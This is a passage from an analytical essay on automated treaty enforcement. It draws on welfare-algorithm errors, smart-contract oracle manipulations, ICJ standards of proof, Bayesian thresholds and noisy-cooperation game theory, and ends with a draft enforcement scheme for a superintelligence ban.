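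Cases with an investigator went wrong about half as often, though they may have been a different kind of case, and their 44% error rate is still very high. The agency also said that most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. A treaty enforcer could make the same mistake if it detected a real excess, such as too many missiles in a zone, and wrongly concluded that the state had meant to cheat.

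Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency could collect a penalty before resolving a claimant's protest. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested in time. In June 2015, with his protest unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. That September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned the money. Teddy Broe, who faced a bill of more than $8,000, said he had never received the agency's messages, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

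The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, after 22 months. It had a financial reason not to look for errors sooner. The fund that received its penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). If governments shared the proceeds of an automatic tariff or a forfeited deposit, they too would have less reason to question a finding.

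By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million. Bauserman and others had sued in 2015, and the state fought the case for seven years. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015. In 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that the plaintiffs could seek damages because they had no other adequate remedy. About 3,000 people then shared a $20 million settlement (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

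### Smart contracts and the oracle problem

Michigan's officials could at least return the money, but when a *smart contract* takes money, often nobody has the power to return it. A smart contract is a program that moves money whenever its conditions are met. It is stored on a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain together. For example, a lending contract holds a borrower's collateral and lets others buy it at a discount if its value falls too far. A treaty's designers would want an automatic penalty to work much like this, and the contract can take only what a party has already deposited.

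A smart contract cannot look up a price itself, because all the computers that run it have to reach the same result and an outside website might give each a different answer. A separate service called an *oracle* therefore writes outside information onto the blockchain. The contract will execute whether or not that information is true, which is known as the *oracle problem*. Signing the data does not solve this problem for smart contracts or for a treaty's sensors.

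On 11 October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg used this weakness to take about $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange run by smart contracts. Mango let customers borrow against the current value of their trades. Eisenberg opened two accounts with about $5 million in each. One account sold contracts on about 488 million MNGO, Mango's own token, to the other at just under four cents per token. Because the accounts had traded with each other, one would gain whatever the other lost.

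Eisenberg then bought large amounts of MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied the oracle's prices. Because few people traded the token, his purchases raised its price by about 1,300% in less than an hour. Each extra cent added nearly $5 million to the paper profit of the account that had bought the contracts. He borrowed other customers' deposits against that profit, withdrew them and let the price collapse, which left Mango with almost worthless collateral.

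The oracle had correctly reported prices from real trades. Using prices from three exchanges did not help, because one buyer could move the price on all three. The equivalent in treaty enforcement is an accurate record of a staged event.

Mango discovered the loss within hours. Eisenberg returned about $67 million after a vote by the token's holders, and called what he had done "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024. In May 2025 the judge overturned all three convictions, two because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district and the third because they had not proved that he made a false statement to Mango. A treaty would need to explicitly make deceiving the enforcer a violation in itself.

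### Several feeds, delays and emergency stops

Developers now usually take the median of many price sources, so one bad source has little effect. Others average prices over time. If a price jumps tenfold for one minute, a 30-minute average rises by only 30%, so an attacker has to keep the price up for longer, at greater expense. The average also responds slowly to a real crash.

Losses from price manipulation seem to have fallen. Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain transactions, counted 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, which cost $386 million. OWASP, a software security group, put 2024 losses from such attacks at $8.8 million. The two used different methods, and OWASP separately counted another $33.8 million for attacks that used very short loans, which often fund price manipulation. But the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain.

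Attackers have also begun to target the computers that supply the data. In April 2026 a smart contract belonging to KelpDAO released tokens worth about $292 million in response to a transaction on another blockchain that had never happened. Only one verification service had to confirm the transaction. According to LayerZero, the company that ran the service, hackers probably working for North Korea took over two of the servers that supplied its information and flooded the others with traffic. KelpDAO's team stopped the contracts 46 minutes later, in time to block further attempts to steal about $100 million. Requiring confirmation from a second, separately run service might have prevented the loss.

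Waiting periods protect a smart contract from hasty or malicious changes, but they also delay repairs. In February 2026 a faulty update at the lender Moonwell valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Automated traders seized borrowers' collateral at that price, leaving lenders with about $1.8 million in unpaid loans. Moonwell's staff spotted the error within minutes, but correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. A treaty could avoid such a delay by making it quicker to suspend a penalty than to impose one.

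An emergency stop returns control to people, who may have interests of their own. In March 2025 a trader drove up the price of a token called JELLY on the exchange Hyperliquid, which left a fund linked to the exchange facing a loss of about $12 million. Hyperliquid's network operators voted to close the market and settled the trades at a much lower price than the oracle's, and the fund made a small profit. The operators had probably stopped a manipulation, but critics pointed out that they had also chosen the price.

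Treaty violations have no market price, so a treaty's oracle would work more like the oracles that settle bets on world events. Polymarket, a betting site, settles disputed results by a vote among holders of a token called UMA. In March 2025 the token holders decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not signed one. A single holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket said the result contradicted its own guidance but refused to refund the losers.

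### From claimants to states

States can resist a false finding much more easily than welfare claimants can. They keep their own records, employ lawyers and scientists, can retaliate, and would not have to wait years for a class action to get a hearing. Small states may be closer to the claimants' position. The Australian court described a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the claimants and the government, and a poor country could face a similar asymmetry if it were accused on the basis of satellite data that only its accuser can collect.

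States' power to retaliate also makes an error more dangerous. If a wrongly punished state raises its own tariffs in response, an automated enforcer may register a second violation and punish that too. Errors in Michigan could not escalate this way because claimants had no means of retaliating.

The welfare errors ended because national institutions could overrule the agencies. An Australian inquiry obtained the government's files, and Michigan's courts held the state responsible for its software's errors. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. A treaty would therefore have to create its own reviewing body, with access to the enforcer's data, and decide in advance who pays compensation.

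Error rates would also be harder to measure in treaty enforcement. Michigan had tens of thousands of findings, and checking a random sample of 100 made by computer alone would have measured their 85% error rate to within about seven percentage points. A treaty enforcer might make only five findings in a decade. Even if all five were correct, its true error rate could be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Designers could test the software on thousands of past alerts, but hardly any of those would be real violations or attempts to frame someone.

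## Standards of proof as decision thresholds

An automated enforcer that made only five findings in a decade would give states little chance to learn its error rate and correct its rules. States would have to decide in advance how certain it must be before it punishes anyone. Courts call this level of certainty the *standard of proof* and describe it in words, but it can also be expressed as a probability, called a decision threshold.

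### Mines in the Corfu Channel

In its first case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, had to decide how much proof to require. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. The mines were of a German type, but that did not show who had laid them.

Britain accused Albania of arranging for Yugoslavia to lay the mines. The ICJ rejected this charge in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). According to the ICJ's summary, such a grave accusation required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

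Britain also argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The Court refused to presume that Albania knew just because the mines were in its waters. But a state's control of its territory can make it impossible for others to get direct proof, so the Court gave Britain more freedom to rely on circumstantial evidence, as IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) explains. The Court would accept inferences only if they left "no room for reasonable doubt".

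Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts the Court sent to the coast reported that Albanian lookouts would normally have seen ships laying mines. The Court concluded that Albania had known about the mines and should have warned shipping. In an editorial comment, *Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the American lawyer Quincy Wright wrote that the same inferences would not have proved complicity. He thought that allowing these inferences had in practice shifted the burden of proof to Albania.

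A treaty could copy the distinction between causing an event and knowing about it. If sensors detected a forbidden explosion but could not show who was responsible, the enforcer might still find that the state where it happened had failed to report it.

### Attacks in the Persian Gulf

In October 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. It attacked more platforms the following April, after a mine damaged one of its warships. Because it claimed self-defence, it had to prove that Iran was responsible.

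In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ decided that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for a missile attack on a tanker or for the mine that struck a US warship. No direct evidence showed what type of missile hit the tanker. Other mines found near the warship had serial numbers matching those on mines from an Iranian ship, which the Court called highly suggestive but not conclusive. Both Iran and Iraq had been laying mines in the Gulf.

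The judgment came sixteen years after the first attack. Iran received no compensation, because the Court also held that the attacks had not breached the trade treaty on which Iran had based its claim.

Two of the judges complained that the Court had not said how much evidence would have been enough. Rosalyn Higgins thought that the Court, as the UN's main court, should make its standards clear. Thomas Buergenthal asked whether the evidence had to be convincing, preponderant, overwhelming or beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court still has no single standard. In a Lund University thesis, Amanda Bills contrasts the "conclusive" and "fully conclusive" proof that the Court requires for grave allegations with its more flexible approach elsewhere.

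### "Fully conclusive" evidence of genocide

The International Court of Justice used the strictest wording in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), where it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. The Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, but not that Serbia was responsible for their acts. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, a charge for which it required only a high level of certainty appropriate to its seriousness.

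Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and governments seldom announce such an intent. The International Court of Justice will infer it from conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, May 2026) argued that these requirements were designed to make findings of genocide rare.

Six months later, on 19 November, the ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) became the first judgment to hold a state responsible for committing genocide. It concerned Myanmar's 2017 military operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents. Nine judges thought that neither an innocent explanation nor a lesser aim, such as driving the Rohingya out, reasonably accounted for the evidence as a whole. The six dissenters thought the majority had not ruled out other reasonable explanations and had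 weakened the standard of proof, according to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026).

Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, writes instead that the judges agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent, and that they disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. If he is right, a numerical threshold would not have settled the case, because the judges would have assigned different probabilities to genocidal intent given the same facts. An automated enforcer would produce one probability and might hide that disagreement.

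Myanmar refused to cooperate with investigators. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) explains that this justified the Court in drawing inferences more freely about matters that only Myanmar knew, but did not oblige Myanmar to disprove genocide. Under the ICJ's rules, according to Just Security, the accuser can lose even if the accused produces no evidence. Robodebt, by contrast, treated an unexplained discrepancy as a debt.

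An enforcer could treat a refusal to cooperate as one more piece of evidence. If 90% of guilty states and 30% of innocent ones would refuse an inspection, a refusal triples the odds of a violation, which is useful but much too weak to decide a case by itself.

### Lower standards for claims and investigations

Eritrea and Ethiopia agreed in 2000 to let a claims commission judge violations of international law during their two-year war. The commission required "clear and convincing" evidence. It declined to use the stricter standard of a criminal trial because it was judging states, not sending individuals to prison. When calculating compensation, it accepted weaker proof of the size of a loss than of whether the loss had occurred.

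The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The team needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a party was responsible. In April 2020 it reported that the evidence met this standard for attributing three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. The team said that it was not a court and could not make a final finding of non-compliance.

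A year later the treaty's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation. This resembles automated enforcement because a penalty followed a technical finding. But the penalty was mild, and governments voted on it after Syria had missed a deadline to declare its weapons.

A finding made under a low standard can mislead if a program treats it as settled fact. The UN mission that investigated Myanmar also used the "reasonable grounds" standard. The ICJ was therefore cautious about the mission's findings but gave them weight because the mission's methods were rigorous, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026). Aceris Law notes that the court gave no weight to outside investigators' legal conclusions. An enforcer could likewise use an inspection team's measurements and interviews without accepting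 the team's verdict as proof.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the enforcer has calculated the probability *p* that a state committed a violation. Let *A* be the harm from a false positive and *B* the harm from a false negative.

Punishing the state is a mistake only if it is innocent, so the expected cost of punishing it is (1 − *p*) × *A*. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the state is guilty, so its expected cost is *p* × *B*. Punishing is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *B*, which rearranges to:

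*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

If a false positive and a false negative are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. It is 75% if a false positive is three times as harmful, and 95% if it is nineteen times as harmful. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Treating this as a ten-to-one ratio of harm gives a threshold of 91%.

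Because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the harms from false positives and false negatives, a more serious accusation does not automatically require a higher threshold. Wrongly convicting a state of genocide does great harm, but so does ignoring a real genocide. The *Separate opinion of Judge Gaja*, written by an ICJ judge in an earlier genocide case, quotes a criminal tribunal's reason for demanding strong proof, which is to guard against convicting people of genocide lightly. That reason concerns only the harm of a false positive.

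The ICJ's high standard makes more sense given how late it applies. The court ruled on Myanmar nine years after the killings, too late to save the victims. The duties that apply earlier have lower thresholds. Akin explains that a state must act to prevent genocide once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk, and must investigate when there are reasonable grounds for suspicion.

The same formula can set the threshold for an inspection. If failing to inspect a real violation is nineteen times as harmful as an unnecessary inspection, inspectors should go in once the probability of a violation exceeds 5%. A treaty could therefore authorize inspections on evidence far too weak for a penalty.

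Governments would have to agree on how bad each kind of error is, which would not be easy. A state that expects to be accused will give more weight to false positives than one that expects to accuse others, so the two could agree on all the evidence and still want different thresholds. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence.

### How much evidence a 95% threshold needs

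In the earlier example of a state where a network checks 10,000 events a year, one event in 100,000 is a violation. Before any alert, the odds that an event is a violation are 1 to 99,999. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. To reach it, by Bayes' rule, the evidence has to multiply the starting odds by 19 × 99,999, or about 1.9 million.

The first detector has a likelihood ratio of 990 and the second check has one of 90. If their errors are independent, their combined ratio is 990 × 90, or about 89,000, which gives a probability of 47%. To reach a ratio of 1.9 million, the enforcer needs further evidence with a ratio of about 21 (1.9 million ÷ 89,000).

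| Threshold | Cost of a false positive compared with a false negative | Combined likelihood ratio needed | Further ratio needed after the two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 3 times | 300,000 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 19 times | 1.9 million | 21 |
| 99% | 99 times | 9.9 million | 111 |

A third independent check as good as the second would meet a 95% threshold but not a 99% one. Detecting radioactive xenon at the station downwind of a medical isotope plant could at most triple the odds, which would raise the probability from 47% to 73%, still below a 75% threshold.

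A likelihood ratio of 1.9 million would be very hard to confirm by experiment. Even if the complete system caught every violation, it could wrongly accuse a state over at most one in 1.9 million innocent events. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to run it on about 5.7 million innocent events without a false positive. That is 570 years of events in one such state, or more than eleven years in fifty of them. Testing each check separately would be quicker, but multiplying the results assumes that the checks do not share errors.

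### Why courts avoid numbers

Courts rarely say what probability they require. In 1978 the American judge Jack Weinstein asked the other judges on his court to put percentages on the usual standards of proof. The judges who gave figures put "clear and convincing" evidence at between 60% and 75%, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at between 76% and 95%. Under the threshold formula, a judge who chose 76% treated a wrongful conviction as about three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, while one who chose 95% treated it as nineteen times as bad.

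Courts avoid numerical standards of proof partly because setting one at 95% would mean openly accepting that some convictions will be wrong, and partly because much of the evidence in court has no measured error rate. In 1996 England's Court of Appeal objected to an expert teaching a jury to use Bayes' rule, because jurors would have to invent figures for how likely a witness was to be mistaken.

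Software that acts on a probability needs a numerical threshold. Diplomats who want to avoid arguing about one could write "clear and convincing" into the treaty and leave engineers to choose the number. It would be better for governments to choose it themselves, because doing so means deciding how much risk of punishing innocent states to accept.

### When a score is not a probability

A classifier's score of 0.97 can be read as a 97% probability only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. About 97% of the pictures that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.97 for showing a missile launcher really show one. Classifiers are often not calibrated, and in 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks tended to be overconfident. One network's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average. A simple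 correction, fitted to examples the network had not trained on, reduced the gap to about one point.

Such a correction may fail when conditions change. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration methods on blurred and distorted images, and the networks' confidence became less reliable as the distortion increased. The confidence of a treaty's classifier could likewise become less reliable when it receives pictures from a new satellite or signals from a country with unfamiliar geology.

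Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on how common violations were in the data used to calibrate it. If half of those examples were violations, a score of 0.97 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.97 ÷ 0.03, or about 32. When only one event in 100,000 is a violation, the probability of a violation at that score is only about 0.03%, but an enforcer that compared the raw score with its 95% threshold would still punish the state.

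### Base rates for particular states

The enforcer also has to start with a base rate for the state it is judging, and small differences in that rate can decide a case. Suppose both checks have confirmed an alert.

| Base rate for the accused state | Probability of a violation after both checks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |

There is too little data to choose between these base rates. A state with no known violations may be honest or may be good at hiding them. A state that has cheated before may be more likely to cheat again, but its government may have changed since, and its rivals may have supplied much of the evidence about its past.

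Using the same base rate for every state would treat them equally, and the enforcer would no longer need an opinion about each government. The treaty would then require the same likelihood ratio, such as 1.9 million, for every finding. But if the true base rate for a law-abiding state were one in a million, a finding that barely met this requirement would have a 66% chance of being right instead of 95%.

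Grave violations are often rare, and mistakes about them are often serious. The base rate already accounts for their rarity, so designers should not also raise the threshold because of it. If they did, the enforcer would count rarity twice and miss more real violations.

### Evidence that someone may have planted

A likelihood ratio measured in tests without faked evidence is too high if somebody might fake the evidence in practice. Suppose the two checks have raised the probability of a violation to 47%, and the enforcer then receives a satellite picture of a forbidden launcher. Such a picture would appear in 80% of real violations and, through honest mistakes, in 1% of innocent cases. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 80, which raises the probability to about 99%.

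Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival would plant such evidence if the state is innocent. The picture would then appear in about 11% of innocent cases. Its likelihood ratio falls to about 7, and the probability of a violation reaches only 87%. Even a 3% chance of planting would keep that probability below 95%.

A better camera would hardly help. Even if it made no errors, faked pictures would still appear in 10% of innocent cases, so the picture's likelihood ratio could not exceed 8. The enforcer would need evidence of a kind the same rival could not also fake.

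It is hard to estimate how likely someone is to plant evidence, but the threshold limits how many successful framings a treaty can tolerate. For 95% of findings to be correct, real violations must outnumber successful framings by at least 19 to 1. If a state commits one violation every ten years, this allows at most one successful framing every 190 years, even if the enforcer catches every violation and makes no honest mistakes.

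## Punishing when the evidence is noisy

An automated enforcer will eventually find an innocent state guilty, however high the treaty sets its threshold. The harm depends on how the penalty works and how the punished state responds. Game theorists have studied the problem since the 1980s with a model called the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*.

### How one error turns into a feud

Suppose a state that complies with a treaty loses 1 a year and gives the other state a benefit of 4. Each gains 3 if both comply and nothing if neither does. If only one complies, it loses 1 and the cheater gains 4. Cheating always saves a state 1 in the current year, so two states that dealt with each other only once would both cheat. When they deal with each other year after year, each can make cheating unprofitable by threatening to stop complying if the other cheats.

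The best-known way to do this is *tit-for-tat*, in which a state complies in the first year and then copies what the other state did the year before. It won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980. But the programs in that tournament always received accurate records of their opponents' moves. In the table below, both states play tit-for-tat, and A's monitoring system wrongly reports in year 1 that B has cheated.

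| Year | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | Complies, but A's system reports a violation |
| 2 | Retaliates | Complies |
| 3 | Complies | Retaliates for year 2 |
| 4 | Retaliates for year 3 | Complies |
| 5 | Complies | Retaliates for year 4 |

The two states keep taking turns retaliating, and each gains an average of 1.5 a year instead of 3. Only another error can break the pattern. If one state fails to notice the other's retaliation, both comply again. If one state mistakes the other's compliance for a violation, both retaliate every year.

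When states play tit-for-tat and both kinds of error are equally likely, each state ends up complying only half the time, however rare the errors are. Rarer errors lengthen both the peaceful periods and the feuds. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels.

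A treaty could do worse still, because retaliatory tariffs are easy to detect. Suppose the states never overlook retaliation, but each wrongly accuses the other on average once in every ten years that the other complies. The first false finding comes after about five years and starts the feud. About ten years later, a second false finding is made against whichever state is complying at the time, and both then retaliate permanently.

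A shared enforcer could avoid part of this problem by not counting the penalties it orders as violations. But B could still retaliate on its own, and has reason to because it knows it complied.

### Generosity and contrition

Molander's remedy is to forgive some violations unconditionally, which he showed a state can do without being open to exploitation. How many it can forgive depends on how well the enforcer separates guilty states from innocent ones. Let *d* be the chance of a finding in a year when a state cheats, *f* the chance in a year when it complies, and *g* the share of findings that the other state forgives. Cheating saves the cost of complying, *c*, but makes it more likely that the cheat will lose a year of the other's compliance, which is worth *b*. If states care about next year as much as this one, cheating doesn't pay when:

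(*d* − *f*) × (1 − *g*) × *b* > *c*

Suppose a state that cheats has a 70% chance of being found in violation, and a compliant state has a 10% chance. If complying has a cost of 1 to a state and a benefit of 4 to the other state, the other state can forgive up to 58% of findings before cheating becomes worthwhile. If both states forgive half of findings, a false finding leads to one act of retaliation on average instead of an endless series.

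Under *contrition*, a state that broke the rules by accident accepts the retaliation and does not hit back. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared contrition with generosity in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, while contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster against players that had adapted.

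However, Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, such as a ministry forgetting to declare a laboratory. The ministry can discover its mistake and accept the penalty. After a false finding, the accused state has nothing to be contrite about, and the accuser doesn't know it has made a mistake. This makes contrite tit-for-tat vulnerable to errors of perception, as Maarten Boerlijst, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund pointed out in 1997. Generosity is the safer remedy for an enforcer, because it works without anyone knowing who made the mistake.

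### How people respond to errors

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle such errors. They had 384 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so games averaged about eight rounds. In most sessions, the computer reversed each move with a probability of 1/8. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move, but not whether their partner had meant to defect.

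The table covers games in which the partner gained four times what the cooperating player gave up. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the strategies from the players' moves in the last four games of each session.

| | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Players who let a partner's first defection pass | 42% | 77% | 66% |
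| Players who resumed cooperation straight after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share using tit-for-tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Estimated share who retaliated only after two or three defections in a row, then forgave | 0% | 74% | 41% |
| Estimated share who always defected | 7% | 5% | 23% |

Many players said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection, and this leniency worked well. At the 1/8 error rate, *tit-for-two-tats*, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have earned an average of 29.7 points against the mix of strategies in the sessions. Tit-for-tat would have earned 29.0, permanent retaliation after a single defection 24.0, and constant defection 21.0. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against irrevocable punishment than against tit-for-tat.

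Leniency was no longer profitable when cooperation was worth only 1.5 times its cost. Constant defection then earned the most and was the most common strategy. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that another team successfully replicated the study in 2016. Short games for small sums are still very different from treaties. In the experiment, an error also actually harmed the partner, whereas a false finding of a treaty violation harms nobody until the penalty begins.

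### What the length of a penalty costs

Suppose an enforcer makes, on average, one false finding every ten years against each of two states. Together, the states would face one every five years. If the penalty is irrevocable, the first false finding ends cooperation, so cooperation would last five years on average, and half of such treaties would end within three and a half years.

If both states instead suspend the treaty for one year and then resume, an average cycle has five years of cooperation and one of punishment, so a sixth of the time is lost. For a penalty of *L* years, the share is *L* ÷ (5 + *L*).

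| Length of penalty | Share of time lost |
|---|---|
| One month | 1.6% |
| Six months | 9% |
| One year | 17% |
| Five years | 50% |
| Permanent | All the time after the first false finding |

These losses grow quickly with the number of members if a finding against one state suspends the treaty for all. With fifty states, the same error rate and one-year suspensions, a false finding would come about ten weeks after each resumption, and the treaty would be suspended 83% of the time. If only the accused state were penalized, each state would spend one year in eleven under penalty.

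### Why penalties on innocent parties can't simply be dropped

The shortest possible penalty seems best in the table, but a penalty also has to deter cheating. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses this trade-off in a cartel. The member firms agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak.

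The firms therefore agree on a *trigger price*. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period, then go back to restricting output. If they set the trigger price and the length of the punishment correctly, no firm gains by cheating, so every price war results from weak demand, and every firm knows this.

The firms have to answer a low price with a price war even when they all know that no firm caused it by overproducing. If they ignored such prices, overproducing would carry no risk and each of them would start. No firm gains by sitting out a price war either, because restricting output alone would only lose it sales.

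The same logic applies to the two states with the one-year suspension. If both comply, the chance of a finding in a given year is about 20%. If one cheats, it rises to about 73%. Each state loses 3 in a suspended year, so cheating adds an expected loss of about 1.6 to save 1, and both states comply. Cutting the suspension to six months would nearly halve the time lost to false findings, but it would also halve the expected loss from cheating to about 0.8, so a state would gain by cheating.

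Suspending a treaty on noisy evidence conflicts with the standards of proof that courts use. When deterrence works perfectly, no state cheats, so every finding of a violation is false. An enforcer that required a 95% probability of guilt, and calculated that probability correctly, would dismiss every case, and states would learn that they could cheat. An automated enforcer could be bound in advance to suspend the treaty anyway, while a council of diplomats might refuse if they believed the accused state was innocent. Such a suspension would make more sense as a no-fault pause than as a verdict.

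Green and Porter give an example in which a price war starts about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars. They based it on Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel in the 1880s. Their model only partly fits a treaty. It assumes that the firms cannot single out a suspect, whereas states can often direct a penalty at one party. It also assumes that the firms understand one another's incentives perfectly. States understand each other's motives less well, so a false finding may also create lasting distrust.

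Green and Porter also note that firms may give up some profit in normal times under the best agreement, because less punishment is needed to deter cheating when the temptation is smaller. A treaty could likewise set a looser limit on weapons and enforce it with shorter suspensions.

### The case for harsh automatic punishment

Critics of leniency argue that states will commit deliberate violations and pass them off as errors. A rule that forgives every isolated violation encourages this. Against tit-for-two-tats, a state can cheat every other year and never face retaliation. The players in the experiment hardly ever tried this. The best exploitative strategy would have earned them only 0.2% more than the best cooperative one when cooperation was most valuable, though about 5% more when it was worth twice its cost. But the players had to guess how their partners would respond, whereas a state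 could read the rule in the treaty.

Random forgiveness is harder to exploit, because every violation still risks punishment. Another defence is to count findings over a longer period. With the error rates used above, a state that cheated every other year would have a 67% chance of at least four findings in a decade, compared with 1.3% for a state that always complied. This method fails if something causes the same false finding every year, such as a medical isotope plant upwind of a sensor.

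There is also a theoretical argument for harsh but rare penalties. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), a blog post on later work by Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, quotes Pearce's explanation that punishing more often but less severely usually loses efficiency, because weaker evidence distinguishes good behaviour from bad less reliably. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the yearly chance of a finding from 70% to 40% for a cheating state and from 10% to 1% for a compliant one. Lengthening the penalty from one year to about eighteen months would keep the deterrent just as strong, but a compliant state would spend about 1.5% of its time under penalty instead of 9%. The advantage disappears if a rival can plant evidence strong enough to meet the stricter threshold.

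Downs (1998) argues in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that a penalty has to outweigh what a state gains from a violation, so deterring a state that would save $20 million by polluting takes a larger penalty than deterring one that would save $2 million. Punishments stronger than tit-for-tat may be necessary when governments care little about the future. Downs also warns that tit-for-tat works less well when states are unsure whether a violation has occurred, as they often are in arms control. He favours formal dispute resolution partly because states with different information will otherwise disagree about what happened and how to punish it.

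Some scholars reply that most violations come from ambiguous rules or a lack of capacity, and that compliance with treaties is good even with little enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answer that compliance may be good because many treaties ask for little change. Downs found a correlation of 0.74 between how much a set of environmental agreements demanded and how strongly they provided for enforcement. This fits his theory, but it doesn't show that the enforcement caused states to comply.

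In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), Downs and David Rocke argued that trade agreements benefit from penalties strong enough to deter violations most of the time, but weak enough for a government to break a rule when pressure at home becomes intense. A government that expected ruinous penalties might not sign at all. An earlier article, Downs, Rocke and Siverson's *Arms Races and Cooperation*, lists imperfect intelligence, deliberate deception and problems of control among the sources of uncertainty between rivals. A harsh penalty does little to prevent an act that a government did not order and could not have stopped.

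Long penalties make the most sense when false findings are rare and cheating is hard to detect. If the yearly chance of a finding were only 10% for a cheating state and 1% for a compliant one, two states would need a suspension of about four years to make cheating unprofitable. A false finding against either state would come only once in fifty years, so they would lose 7% of the time to suspensions. If false findings came every five years, they would lose 44% of the time to suspensions of the same length.

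Leniency also works only if states expect to need each other later. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz models regulators who get the best results from firms by being "at once vengeful and forgiving", but only if the firms care enough about future inspections to give up a quick gain. A state that could build a decisive weapon during its one forgiven violation might not care what happens later. A harsh penalty would deter such a state only if it took effect before the weapon was ready.

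## Graduated, reversible and compensable sanctions

A treaty cannot avoid every false finding without giving up deterrence, so its designers have to limit the harm each mistake does. They can start with mild measures and add heavier ones as the evidence grows, choose measures that the enforcer can undo, and promise to compensate an innocent state for its losses. States have tried all three, mostly in systems where governments or courts make the decisions.

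### Penalties that grow with the evidence

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has had a graduated list of responses since 1992. Members can offer a non-complying state technical or financial help, caution it, or suspend some of its rights under the treaty.

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes steeper escalation to enforce a ban on superintelligence. A state that suspects another of a violation sends it a query, which the accused state must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If doubts remain, a council of 15 states can order a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site, which the accused state must open within 24 hours. If the council then finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, which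 range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

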